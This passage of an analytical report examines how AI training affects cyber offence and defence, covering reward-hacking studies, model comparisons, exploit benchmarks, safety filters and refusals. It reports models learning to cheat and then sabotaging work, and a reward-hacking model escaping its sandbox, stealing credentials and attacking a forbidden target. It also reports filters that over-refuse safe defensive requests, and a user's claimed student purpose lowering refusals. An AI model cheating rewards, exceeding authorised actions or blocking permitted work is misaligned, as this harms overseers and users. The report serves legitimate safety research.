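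Anthropic repeated the procedure in December 2025 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, first training it on documents that described 52 biases. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, this model also sought the reward model's approval in situations unlike those in its training, and it hid this aim from automated red teaming. Both models apparently learned something more general than a list of tricks. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the documents, because both models then practised exploiting the biases.

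EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more clearly separates the ability to cheat from the inclination to do so. The non-profit research group built programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in their automatic marking, then fine-tuned models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. After this training, Qwen models used the unfamiliar exploits more often, but only when explicitly asked to cheat. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models used them more often whether or not they were asked. The same training may therefore make one model better at cheating on request and another more inclined to cheat on its own.

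In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat could lead a model to misbehave well beyond cheating. They taught a model about a few ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme where these methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it then sabotaged other work and cooperated with malicious users. According to the team, reading about the methods did not cause this by itself, and the wider misbehaviour appeared after the model had been rewarded for using them.

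The team found that telling the model during training that cheating is allowed makes it much less likely to misbehave elsewhere, although it still cheats on the training tasks. This method, called inoculation prompting, works on the same principle as the request from the security class, because an assistant that exploits a flaw with permission need not be malicious.

It also has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil, so that the instruction would account for the bad code. After training, the copies behaved much better without the instruction. But they gave misaligned answers again under innocent instructions, including one to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

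This may be less of a problem with reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying someone else's. Dubiński and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that called for wrong answers. The first version learned from its own wrong answers, to imitate reinforcement learning, and the second learned from another model's. When the instruction was repeated with other questions, 11.6% of the first version's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% of the second's. Instructions that only resembled the original had no effect on the first version. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

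### Knowledge, reward and framing

These experiments changed different things, so they do not all bear on the same question.

| Experiment | What differed between the versions | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Betley's insecure code | Whether the user asked for the flaws, and why | The code in the answers |
| ElZemity and colleagues | Warnings, legal limits and defensive explanations | The attacks described |
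| Hu and colleagues | Whether Claude cheats, and whether cheating pays | The topic and vocabulary |
| Tice and colleagues | How AI behaves in a small part of the text | The size of the model and its later training |
| MacDiarmid's inoculation prompting | Whether the instructions permit cheating | The reward for cheating |

The first two experiments and the last varied framing, meaning the purpose or permission that accompanies the material. Hu's and Tice's experiments varied what the text says AI systems do. Only MacDiarmid's team examined knowledge and reward in turn, testing the model after it had read about the hacks and again after it had earned rewards for using them. Framing had an effect in every experiment that varied it, and a large effect in most. There is much less evidence that knowledge of attacks alone changes a model's disposition.

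None of these studies trained a model on complete threat models. A suitable experiment would train one copy of a model on plain instructions for a set of attacks, a second on a defender's analysis of the same attacks covering the cause, route and fix, and a third on harmless text of the same length. Researchers would then test all three copies for defensive skill, offensive skill and general conduct. The tests would include prompts that resemble the training text, since ordinary questions can miss the effect of the training.

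### Would it happen in a large, realistic training run?

These set-ups are artificial. No developer fine-tunes a product on nothing but insecure code, the Kent models were tiny by current standards, and real training data is varied and mostly harmless. The mixing experiments partly address this, because some misbehaviour remained under the right prompt even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. But 5% is still a large share, and those experiments involved fine-tuning a finished model, which a few thousand examples can sway more easily than a model in the middle of a long training run.

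Attempts in 2026 to reproduce MacDiarmid's result with open-weight models have had mixed success. The models readily learned to cheat on programming tasks, but wider misbehaviour appeared in some and hardly at all in others, even among models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In some models, though not in Anthropic's, documents about the hacks increased misbehaviour even before the models were rewarded for hacking. Wider misbehaviour was nearly absent in models that discovered the hacks without first being given such documents. The documents might lead a model to treat its hacks as examples of one bad habit, but the experiments also differed in models, tasks and training methods.

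Anthropic has since run the largest test. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments they knew could be cheated. They regard it as a plausible stand-in for what might have happened if Anthropic had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests of hacking skill, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get the answer key. In one simulation, it was told not to attack any target outside the test, but it attacked one anyway after describing it as real. The version the team started from never made an unauthorised attack.

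This largely answers the objection about scale, but it concerns training by reward rather than training on text. The model had earned its rewards by cheating in many environments, which the team had chosen because they allowed cheating. It still behaved well when nothing in a test would obviously score its work, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Anthropic says it is repairing or removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but also that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

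That pattern matters when models learn threat modelling through practice. When a model learns to find flaws in software, an automatic checker usually rewards each success, and a security agent at work often has an equally clear goal, such as getting into a system. If the checker can be fooled, the model may learn that getting around the rules is part of the job, and security work gives it the most opportunity to do so.

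## Comparisons of released models whose cyber training differed

Developers also vary the security training of the models they release. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic released one model that it had trained to find and repair software flaws and another whose hacking skill it had tried to reduce. It also released two that it says became skilled at hacking without deliberate security training. Comparing these models can serve as a natural experiment, in which cases differ in the factor of interest but no researcher arranged the difference.

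Comparisons of released models are rough experiments because the models differed in more than their cyber training. Newer models were usually better at programming and reasoning, and some may have been larger. Testers also allowed different amounts of time, money or attempts. A clean comparison would need two copies of one model that differed only in their cyber training. Outsiders also have to rely on the developer's account of what a model's training contained.

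### Claude Sonnet 4.5: lessons for defenders only

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided improving skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. In the simple model of overlap, the team taught the shared skills (S) and the defender's own (D) but not the attacker's own (A).

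Sonnet 4.5 did well on two public benchmarks. One of them, Cybench, consists of challenges from capture-the-flag competitions. With ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also solved more challenges with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, solved with ten.

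CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from rough descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws with a spending limit of $2 per flaw. With thirty attempts and no such limit, it reproduced 66.7%, at about $45 per flaw. The larger budget more than doubled the score without any further training, so comparing models that had different budgets can be misleading.

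Both benchmarks reward offensive steps as well as defensive ones. A capture-the-flag solver usually has to break into something. In CyberGym, the model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, in effect a proof of concept. Some capture-the-flag challenges are closer to a defender's job. In one, Sonnet 4.5 extracted malware from recorded network traffic and decrypted it in 38 minutes. Anthropic estimates this would take a skilled person at least an hour.

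There is much less evidence on patching. Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to repair flaws from CyberGym, and the model judged 15% of its own patches equivalent to the ones people had written. That figure may be too low, because a flaw often has several good repairs and the model compared each patch with only one. Anthropic published no patching score for an earlier model and no separate score for advanced exploitation. Without those scores, nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for this training or tell whether leaving out lessons in attack limited the model's ability to attack.

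The higher scores could come from the security training or from general progress. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models got better at capture-the-flag challenges as a by-product of becoming more useful assistants. The comparison with Opus 4.1 is modest evidence that the training helped, because Sonnet 4.5 came out only two months later, which is a short time for general progress, and was the cheaper model. Training for defensive work also seems to have left the model able to reason from an attacker's perspective. Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike, which tried the model before release, praised it for generating creative attack scenarios.

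### Claude Mythos Preview: skill as a by-product

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected organisations, mainly maintainers of important software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have its security skills. They attribute these skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model much better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

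Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. When Anthropic asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

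In another test, models looked for crashes in about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from each starting point on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two mildest levels. It also reached the most serious level, where an attacker controls what the program does next, in ten fully updated programs.

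Mild crashes only about doubled, while successful exploits went from almost none to routine. General improvement could produce this pattern without any training in exploitation, because an exploit takes many steps. As in the earlier example of a 50-step attack, a model that becomes somewhat more reliable at each step becomes far more likely to complete the attack.

This also means that a model's relative weakness at attack can disappear quickly. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Defenders who relied on that difference would have lost most of it with the next model, though Anthropic says it never set out to close the gap.

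The Firefox figure needs some qualification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits were mostly variations on a few attacks. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test. In all, it could use four flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer.

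The claim that the model was "not explicitly trained" rules out deliberate training in hacking, but the model may still have had relevant practice. Ordinary training in programming may include diagnosing crashes and reviewing code for mistakes, which are useful for exploitation too.

Independent testing supports the claim that Mythos Preview was more capable, though its lead looks smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Counting steps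 includes partial progress, so improvement looks gradual rather than like the sudden jump seen when counting only finished exploits.

The AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also failed at first to finish a simulated attack on industrial equipment. By July, the Institute was reporting that the model had finished it in three of ten attempts, which suggests that a first failure is a poor guide to a model's limits.

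### Claude Opus 4.7: an attempt to reduce the skill

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. In the announcement, Anthropic said the new model's cyber abilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview. It also said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it had tried to weaken the model's hacking skill while leaving its other skills alone. It did not explain how it had done this or claim that the attempt had worked.

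The scores are compatible with Anthropic having suppressed some of Opus 4.7's cyber capability. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post by thezvi, cites the model's system card, in which Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 both score 96% on Cybench, and score 73% and 74% respectively on CyberGym. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced full exploits in three of 250 attempts (1.2%) and Opus 4.6 in two (0.8%). But the rate of partial success, where the model controls the crash without completing the attack, rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7. If Anthropic did suppress some capability, the effect was confined to the last stage of the attack.

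Opus 4.7 might have scored about the same without any attempt to suppress its hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model 157 on an index that combines many benchmarks of general ability, and gives Anthropic's February model 156. If general ability hardly changed, hacking ability would probably have changed little too. But Anthropic reports a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, which should have raised the cyber scores somewhat, since that kind of skill supposedly made Mythos Preview a good hacker.

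Small differences between these scores also mean very little. Two documents published nine days apart give different CyberGym scores for Opus 4.6, 67% in the system card for Mythos Preview and 74% in the other. To find out whether selective reduction works, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without it.

### Claude Opus 5: no deliberate cyber training

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, so any skill in the subject probably came from general improvement. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which it replaced, and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

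| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Full exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, ten attempts each | 2 | 99 | 132 |
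| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 had no deliberate security training, yet it produced six times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The first row supports this. The third row supports it less strongly, because the model starts the Firefox test with a set of crashes to work from, and partial success means it has already begun to exploit one.

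SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploitation as a deliberate result of not training it on offensive tasks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train that model in hacking either, yet the model produced full Firefox exploits in about 72% of attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5. Some other difference must matter, such as size or general ability, unless the two statements about training mean different things. The system card also does not establish whether Mythos 5 had any security training, so that model's lead over Opus 5 can't be attributed to such training.

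The size of the lead also depends on effort. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that in a test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. In the Chrome test, whenever the model stopped early, Anthropic sent a message urging it to keep trying. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the test's 16 stages, so part of its apparent lack of skill was a tendency to give up.

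The gap between Opus 5 and the two Mythos models almost disappeared on simulated company networks. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as good as both Mythos models at attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside them. It finished the 32-step simulation in eight of ten attempts. In a newer simulation with antivirus software and other basic protections, it once reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

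These simulated networks contain old software, insecure settings and reused passwords. A model can get through them without inventing a difficult exploit, so weakness at exploitation hinders it little. Saxe observes that most real break-ins depend on neglect, which suggests that many real companies have similar weaknesses and that a model that is poor at exploiting browsers may still be good enough to attack them.

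### What Opus 5's filters allow and block

Anthropic measured these abilities with the safety filters off, but ordinary customers get the model with them on. The filters consist of a detector that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and a separate language model that decides whether to block anything the detector flags as suspicious.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's scheme for its earlier model Fable 5 sorts requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Opus 5's filters follow the same scheme, with the main change that anyone may now use the model to look for flaws in source code. The filters are also meant to allow secure programming, fixing known flaws, responding to break-ins and changing a system's settings to defend it. They block penetration testing, writing exploits and searching for flaws in compiled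 programs.

Source code is the text that programmers write, and a compiled program is the machine-readable version that users install. Anthropic reasons that people who build software have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This is a sensible but imperfect guess about who is asking. Anyone, including a criminal, can read open-source code, and a hospital that depends on a commercial program usually has only the compiled version, which it can't use Opus 5 to check without special permission. The blogger thezvi notes that the rule favours companies that keep their source code private.

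The change should still help defenders, because Anthropic expects the filters to intervene about 85% less often than on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic's own applications automatically send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead.

Anthropic also hired outside testers to try to get past the filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on the other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours without success, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed after 150 attempts at each task. These results are encouraging, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency could spend far more than 100 hours and would need only one method that worked.

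### The same ability for different users

A developer can also use filters to make two products from one model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, for vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Fable 5 passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 answers them. A user who got past Fable 5's filters would therefore have the full ability of Mythos 5. If a developer instead leaves a skill out of training, a successful jailbreak gives the attacker only whatever skill the model picked up anyway.

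Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also lifts Opus 5's blocks for verified professionals who look for flaws to report, and companies can apply for permission to carry out penetration tests. Anthropic has since widened defenders' access to Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help the maintainers of open-source software.

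OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber is a more permissive variant of GPT-5.4 for vetted users. It is a useful comparison for Anthropic's models because its stated difference from GPT-5.4 is in which requests it will accept. If it scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a hacking test, the most likely reason would be that it refused less, as with gpt-oss's biology scores. If refusals are what limit defenders, a developer can therefore make a model much more useful to them without improving its skill.

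A permissive variant of a model is still limited by the model's underlying skill. In the AI Security Institute's April test, GPT-5.4 ranked below Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Fewer refusals alone would not have let GPT-5.4 match Mythos Preview.

All of these schemes depend on knowing who the user is, much like the American export rule of 2021. They are easier to operate than that rule in one respect, because the developer runs the model on its own computers and so can watch what customers do and withdraw their access. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview for misuse but did not block requests, because it had already vetted the partners.

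### What withholding training can achieve

Across these releases, hacking ability rose even where developers say they did not teach it. On the Firefox test, the rate of full exploits in Anthropic's Opus models rose from 0.8% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 1.2%, then 8.8%, then 52.4% for Opus 5 in July. Anthropic had tried to reduce the skill in one of these models and did not deliberately train Opus 5 in it. A developer who leaves security out of training therefore can't assume that the model is harmless, and has to test it as carefully as any other.

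The effect of withholding exploit training is much harder to determine. Opus 5 might have matched Mythos 5 if Anthropic had trained it on exploits, or it might have gained almost nothing, as gpt-oss did from its 264 capture-the-flag challenges. General programming training had perhaps already taught Opus 5 and gpt-oss most of what exploit training would have added. Withholding training probably has more effect on skills that general training barely covers. GPT-Red became much better than GPT-5.5 at attacking AI agents after training specifically on that task, so omitting that training would have kept a substantial ability out of the model, at least for a time.

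If general progress brings offensive skill anyway, a developer who leaves out training in patching and code review may slow defenders without slowing attackers much. This argument would be stronger if anyone had shown that defensive training adds more to defence than to attack. Sonnet 4.5 was the best opportunity so far to find out, but Anthropic reported its progress mainly on tests of skills that are useful to both attackers and defenders.

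## Tests that separate finding a flaw from exploiting it

Several benchmarks avoid the problem with Sonnet 4.5's results by scoring the stages of an attack separately. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses three stages, which are analysis, proof of concept and exploit, and illustrates them with a flaw in PHP, a language for building websites. The analysis explains that one PHP function handles errors badly and can write data outside the memory set aside for it. The proof of concept uses the flaw to crash PHP. The exploit, published in 2016, lets an attacker run commands on the server. Some benchmarks also test patching.

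If finding and exploiting flaws were one skill, a model's score at one stage should predict its score at the next. A gap between the scores suggests that exploitation needs something extra, the A in the simple model of the overlap, but exploits may just be harder. The evidence for separate skills is stronger if one model leads at finding flaws and another leads at exploiting them, because a difference in difficulty alone would not reverse their order.

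Even a clear reversal would provide little evidence about the effects of training, because all these benchmarks test finished models. A model may be weak at exploiting flaws because its developer left exploits out of its training, or because it is not yet capable enough. Even if a finished model is much better at one skill than the other, training one might still improve both. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training.

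### One set of flaws, three tasks

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) collects 40 flaws from 25 real software projects, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is used for three tasks. In Detect, an AI agent gets the code and must find a flaw without help. In Exploit, it gets a report describing the flaw and must carry out a particular attack. In Patch, it must repair the flaw without breaking the program. One flaw let any user of a platform called Lunary delete other people's projects. The exploit is to log in as one user and delete another's project, and the patch adds a check to a single line of code.

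The researchers ran two of the models in both a commercial coding tool and their own simpler agent, which could only type commands. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within three attempts.

| Model and software | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) in the plainer agent | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
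| OpenAI's o3 in Codex CLI | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| OpenAI's o3 in the plainer agent | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |

Both models were much better at patching than at exploiting in the commercial tools, but this advantage disappeared in the plainer agent. The models had roughly the same knowledge in both cases, so much of the gap probably came from the tools, which are designed for editing code. Refusals may also have widened the gap, since o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI, compared with 0.37% in the plainer agent. If it refused exploits more often than patches, its exploit score partly reflects those refusals as well as its ability.

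The Detect scores are low partly because the agent has to prove each discovery with a working exploit, so Detect doesn't measure finding alone. The main difference between Detect and Exploit is that the agent gets the report only in Exploit. Running in the plainer agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of the 40 flaws with the report, but only two when it also had to find the flaw. Finding the flaw was the main obstacle for these 2025 models.

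### EVMbench and the attacks that came later

EVMbench sets the same three tasks for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released it in February 2026, with 120 flaws from past auditing contests. The best agent found 45.6% of the flaws and scored 72.2% at exploiting a selected subset. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators also considered finding flaws the main obstacle. When the creators gave an agent hints, its exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7%. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Difficulty finding flaws therefore limited both attack and defence, which suggests that the two share much of the same skill for these contracts.

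Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with more models and settings, and some models ranked differently at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.2%, but Sonnet scored slightly higher on exploits, at 61.1% to Opus's 58.3%. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 entries at finding flaws and joint fourth of 15 at exploiting them. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found twice as many flaws but scored lower on exploits. Among the fifteen entries that took both tests, the rank correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.2, so how well a model found flaws did not predict how well it exploited them.

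Much of the change in ranking between finding and exploiting flaws may be luck, so these reversals may not show that the two are separate skills. Most entries had a single run, and the exploit score depends on only 24 flaws. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on exploits at its low reasoning setting and 16.7% at its medium one, a bigger difference than the one between the two Gemini models.

The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the contest flaws. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 22 real attacks that happened after all the tested models were released. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases where its answer could be graded. Five agents then had six hours each to exploit every flaw, on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the real attack. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on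 a plan, and some stopped after repeated failures.

So exploiting flaws was the main obstacle on real targets, while finding them had been the main obstacle on contest code. Which task is harder, and by how much, depends on which flaws a benchmark includes. Two of the paper's three authors have worked at BlockSec, a blockchain security company with a commercial interest in showing that clients still need human auditors. The result may also be out of date because models have improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw it was tested on in a collection of smart contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. The model may have read about some of those attacks, however.

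### From a crash to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests exploitation without discovery. It gives the model a description of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and its patch, then measures how far the model gets through 16 steps towards a full exploit. The steps fall into five groups: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the engine's protective boundary, extending that control beyond the boundary, and taking over the program. Automatic checks use random secrets, so a model can't pass a step just by claiming success.

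In May 2026, eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the boundary, on one of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of them. The public models could therefore trigger flaws far more often than they could exploit them, but this gap did not last. That July, Opus 5 produced many full exploits in Anthropic's similar Chrome test.

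*POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) examined where four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, went wrong on 55 capture-the-flag challenges and ten flaws from real software. The models often understood the flaw and had a sound plan, then got details wrong when they turned the plan into code. They were also much better at diagnosing a failed attempt than at fixing it. Turning an analysis into an exploit therefore depends partly on careful programming and the ability to recover from mistakes. General training also improves these skills, which may be why Anthropic's models became good at writing exploits without being deliberately taught to.

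Epoch AI looked at whether finding and exploiting flaws had improved at the same rate. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. It had no comparable measure of discovery, because no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Instead, it counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

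Those organisations had also begun to search much harder, helped by up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that exploitation had clearly improved a great deal, while the improvement in discovery was uncertain. This is some evidence that the two skills can advance at different speeds, although discovery may have improved more than the available measurements show.

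The same analysis also contains evidence that finding and exploiting flaws are overlapping skills. Despite those four false alarms, curl's maintainers said that Mythos Preview did not raise many, and the internet company Cloudflare said the same. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploits, which helps it check that a suspected flaw is real. Leaving exploitation out of a model's training could therefore also make it somewhat less accurate for defenders.

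### How close a proof of concept comes to an attack

CyberDualEval, published in November 2026, examines the middle stage most closely. It has 430 tasks, most based on flaws in real software, and each has analysis, proof-of-concept and exploit phases. In the analysis phase, the model gets the code and has to find the flaw. In the other two phases, it also gets a description of the flaw. The model starts each phase afresh, so refusing one doesn't prevent it from attempting the next.

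Security experts gave each proof of concept a Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how much work would remain before someone could use it in an attack.

| Level | What the proof of concept achieves | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the flaw is real, for example with a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
| 2 | Gives limited control, such as altering a small area of memory | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
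| 3 | Gives strong control that still needs adapting to a target | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | Already does something unauthorised, or needs only a trivial change | A competent engineer, perhaps even a basic operator | 193 |

In the earlier example of the photograph viewer, an image that crashes the program would be at level 1. But 45% of the tasks are at level 4, where demonstrating the flaw is almost the same as exploiting it. Suppose a website runs any command that a visitor types into a form. A tester can prove this by entering a harmless command, and an attacker only has to replace that command with a harmful one.

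Three experts scored every task, and their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). Any two experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time. Saebo and colleagues treat proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe and those at levels 3 and 4 as risky, and two experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe 82.4% of the time. The cases on which they disagreed will also be hard for an automatic filter to classify.

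### Exploits with and without a proof of concept

Saebo and colleagues then tested whether the levels predict how much a proof of concept helps an attacker. They asked two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits for 76 flaws, with and without a working proof of concept. Nothing else differed, so any change in the success rate came from the proof of concept.

Supplying one led to no successful exploits at level 1. The benefit jumped between levels 2 and 3. The table shows the number of successes at the two higher levels.

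| Flaws | DeepSeek without | DeepSeek with | MiMo without | MiMo with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 at level 3 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| 27 at level 4 | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

Both models also used far less computation at these levels when they had the proof of concept, so it saved work even on flaws they could have exploited without it.

The experiment suggests that defensive output becomes offensive help partway through the proof-of-concept stage, roughly where a demonstration starts to give strong control over the target. Allowing every proof of concept would therefore let through a good deal of attack work even if all exploits were blocked, while blocking every proof of concept would deny defenders the harmless crashes they need to confirm and rank flaws.

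The samples are small. DeepSeek's rise from 15 to 26 is too large to attribute to chance, but its three extra successes at level 3 could easily be chance. A change as large as MiMo's at level 4 would occur about one time in ten even if the proof of concept made no difference. Level 1 had only 12 flaws. Nine of them had no known exploit to compare against, and some of those may be impossible to exploit. The level 4 result is also partly true by definition, because the experts chose that level for demonstrations that were already almost attacks.

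A developer might still use this to choose training tasks, keeping those where success means a crash and excluding those where success means a break-in. The experiment did not test that idea, because it gave models finished proofs of concept. Learning to produce crashes could also teach a model something it later uses in exploits.

### What ten models refused

Saebo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark on seven closed models and three open-weight ones. Five of the closed models refused every unsafe request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every request for a proof of concept, whatever its level. The 157 low-level proofs of concept make up 27% of the safe requests, so refusing those accounts for nearly all of the 28% that GPT-6 Astra refused. Claude Opus 5.5, at 62%, must also have refused about half of the analysis requests.

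The other two closed models accepted some proofs of concept, but their refusals barely distinguished the safe ones from the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-level (safer) proofs of concept and 13% of the high-level (riskier) ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-level ones (93%) than the high-level ones (76%).

The companies' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so these refusals are poor evidence of how the models themselves would respond. The refusal counts also overstate what users lose, because the researchers counted a refusal whenever the service passed a request to an older model. Almost all of Opus 5.5's refusals were of this kind, and Opus 5 might have answered a real customer's request.

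In 12 cases, a filter or refusal stopped Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra only after the model had saved a working proof of concept or exploit. On average, Opus 4.8 had processed about 247,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, before a refusal came. The user's stated purpose also affected how some models responded. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests when the user gave no explanation, but only 20.8% when the user claimed to be doing a university assignment. The same claim made Opus 5.5 accept fewer safe requests.

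The open-weight models rarely refused. Of the 1,290 requests, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek refused five and MiMo refused ten. Because filters hardly interfered, these models' scores are the most useful for comparing skills within a model. Among the tasks with automatic checks, the three models completed 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Models that could analyse these flaws could mostly exploit them too, unlike the public models that stalled in ExploitBench. Many of the tasks involve web applications, which are often easier to exploit than a heavily protected browser. The safe and risky tasks aren't equally difficult, though, because the models had to find the flaw themselves only in the analysis tasks.

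Hugging Face's security team ran into the same kind of filter in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the log of a break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team wanted a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched and a way to separate real damage from decoys. None of this analysis required a new exploit. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the filters had also blocked malware analysis.

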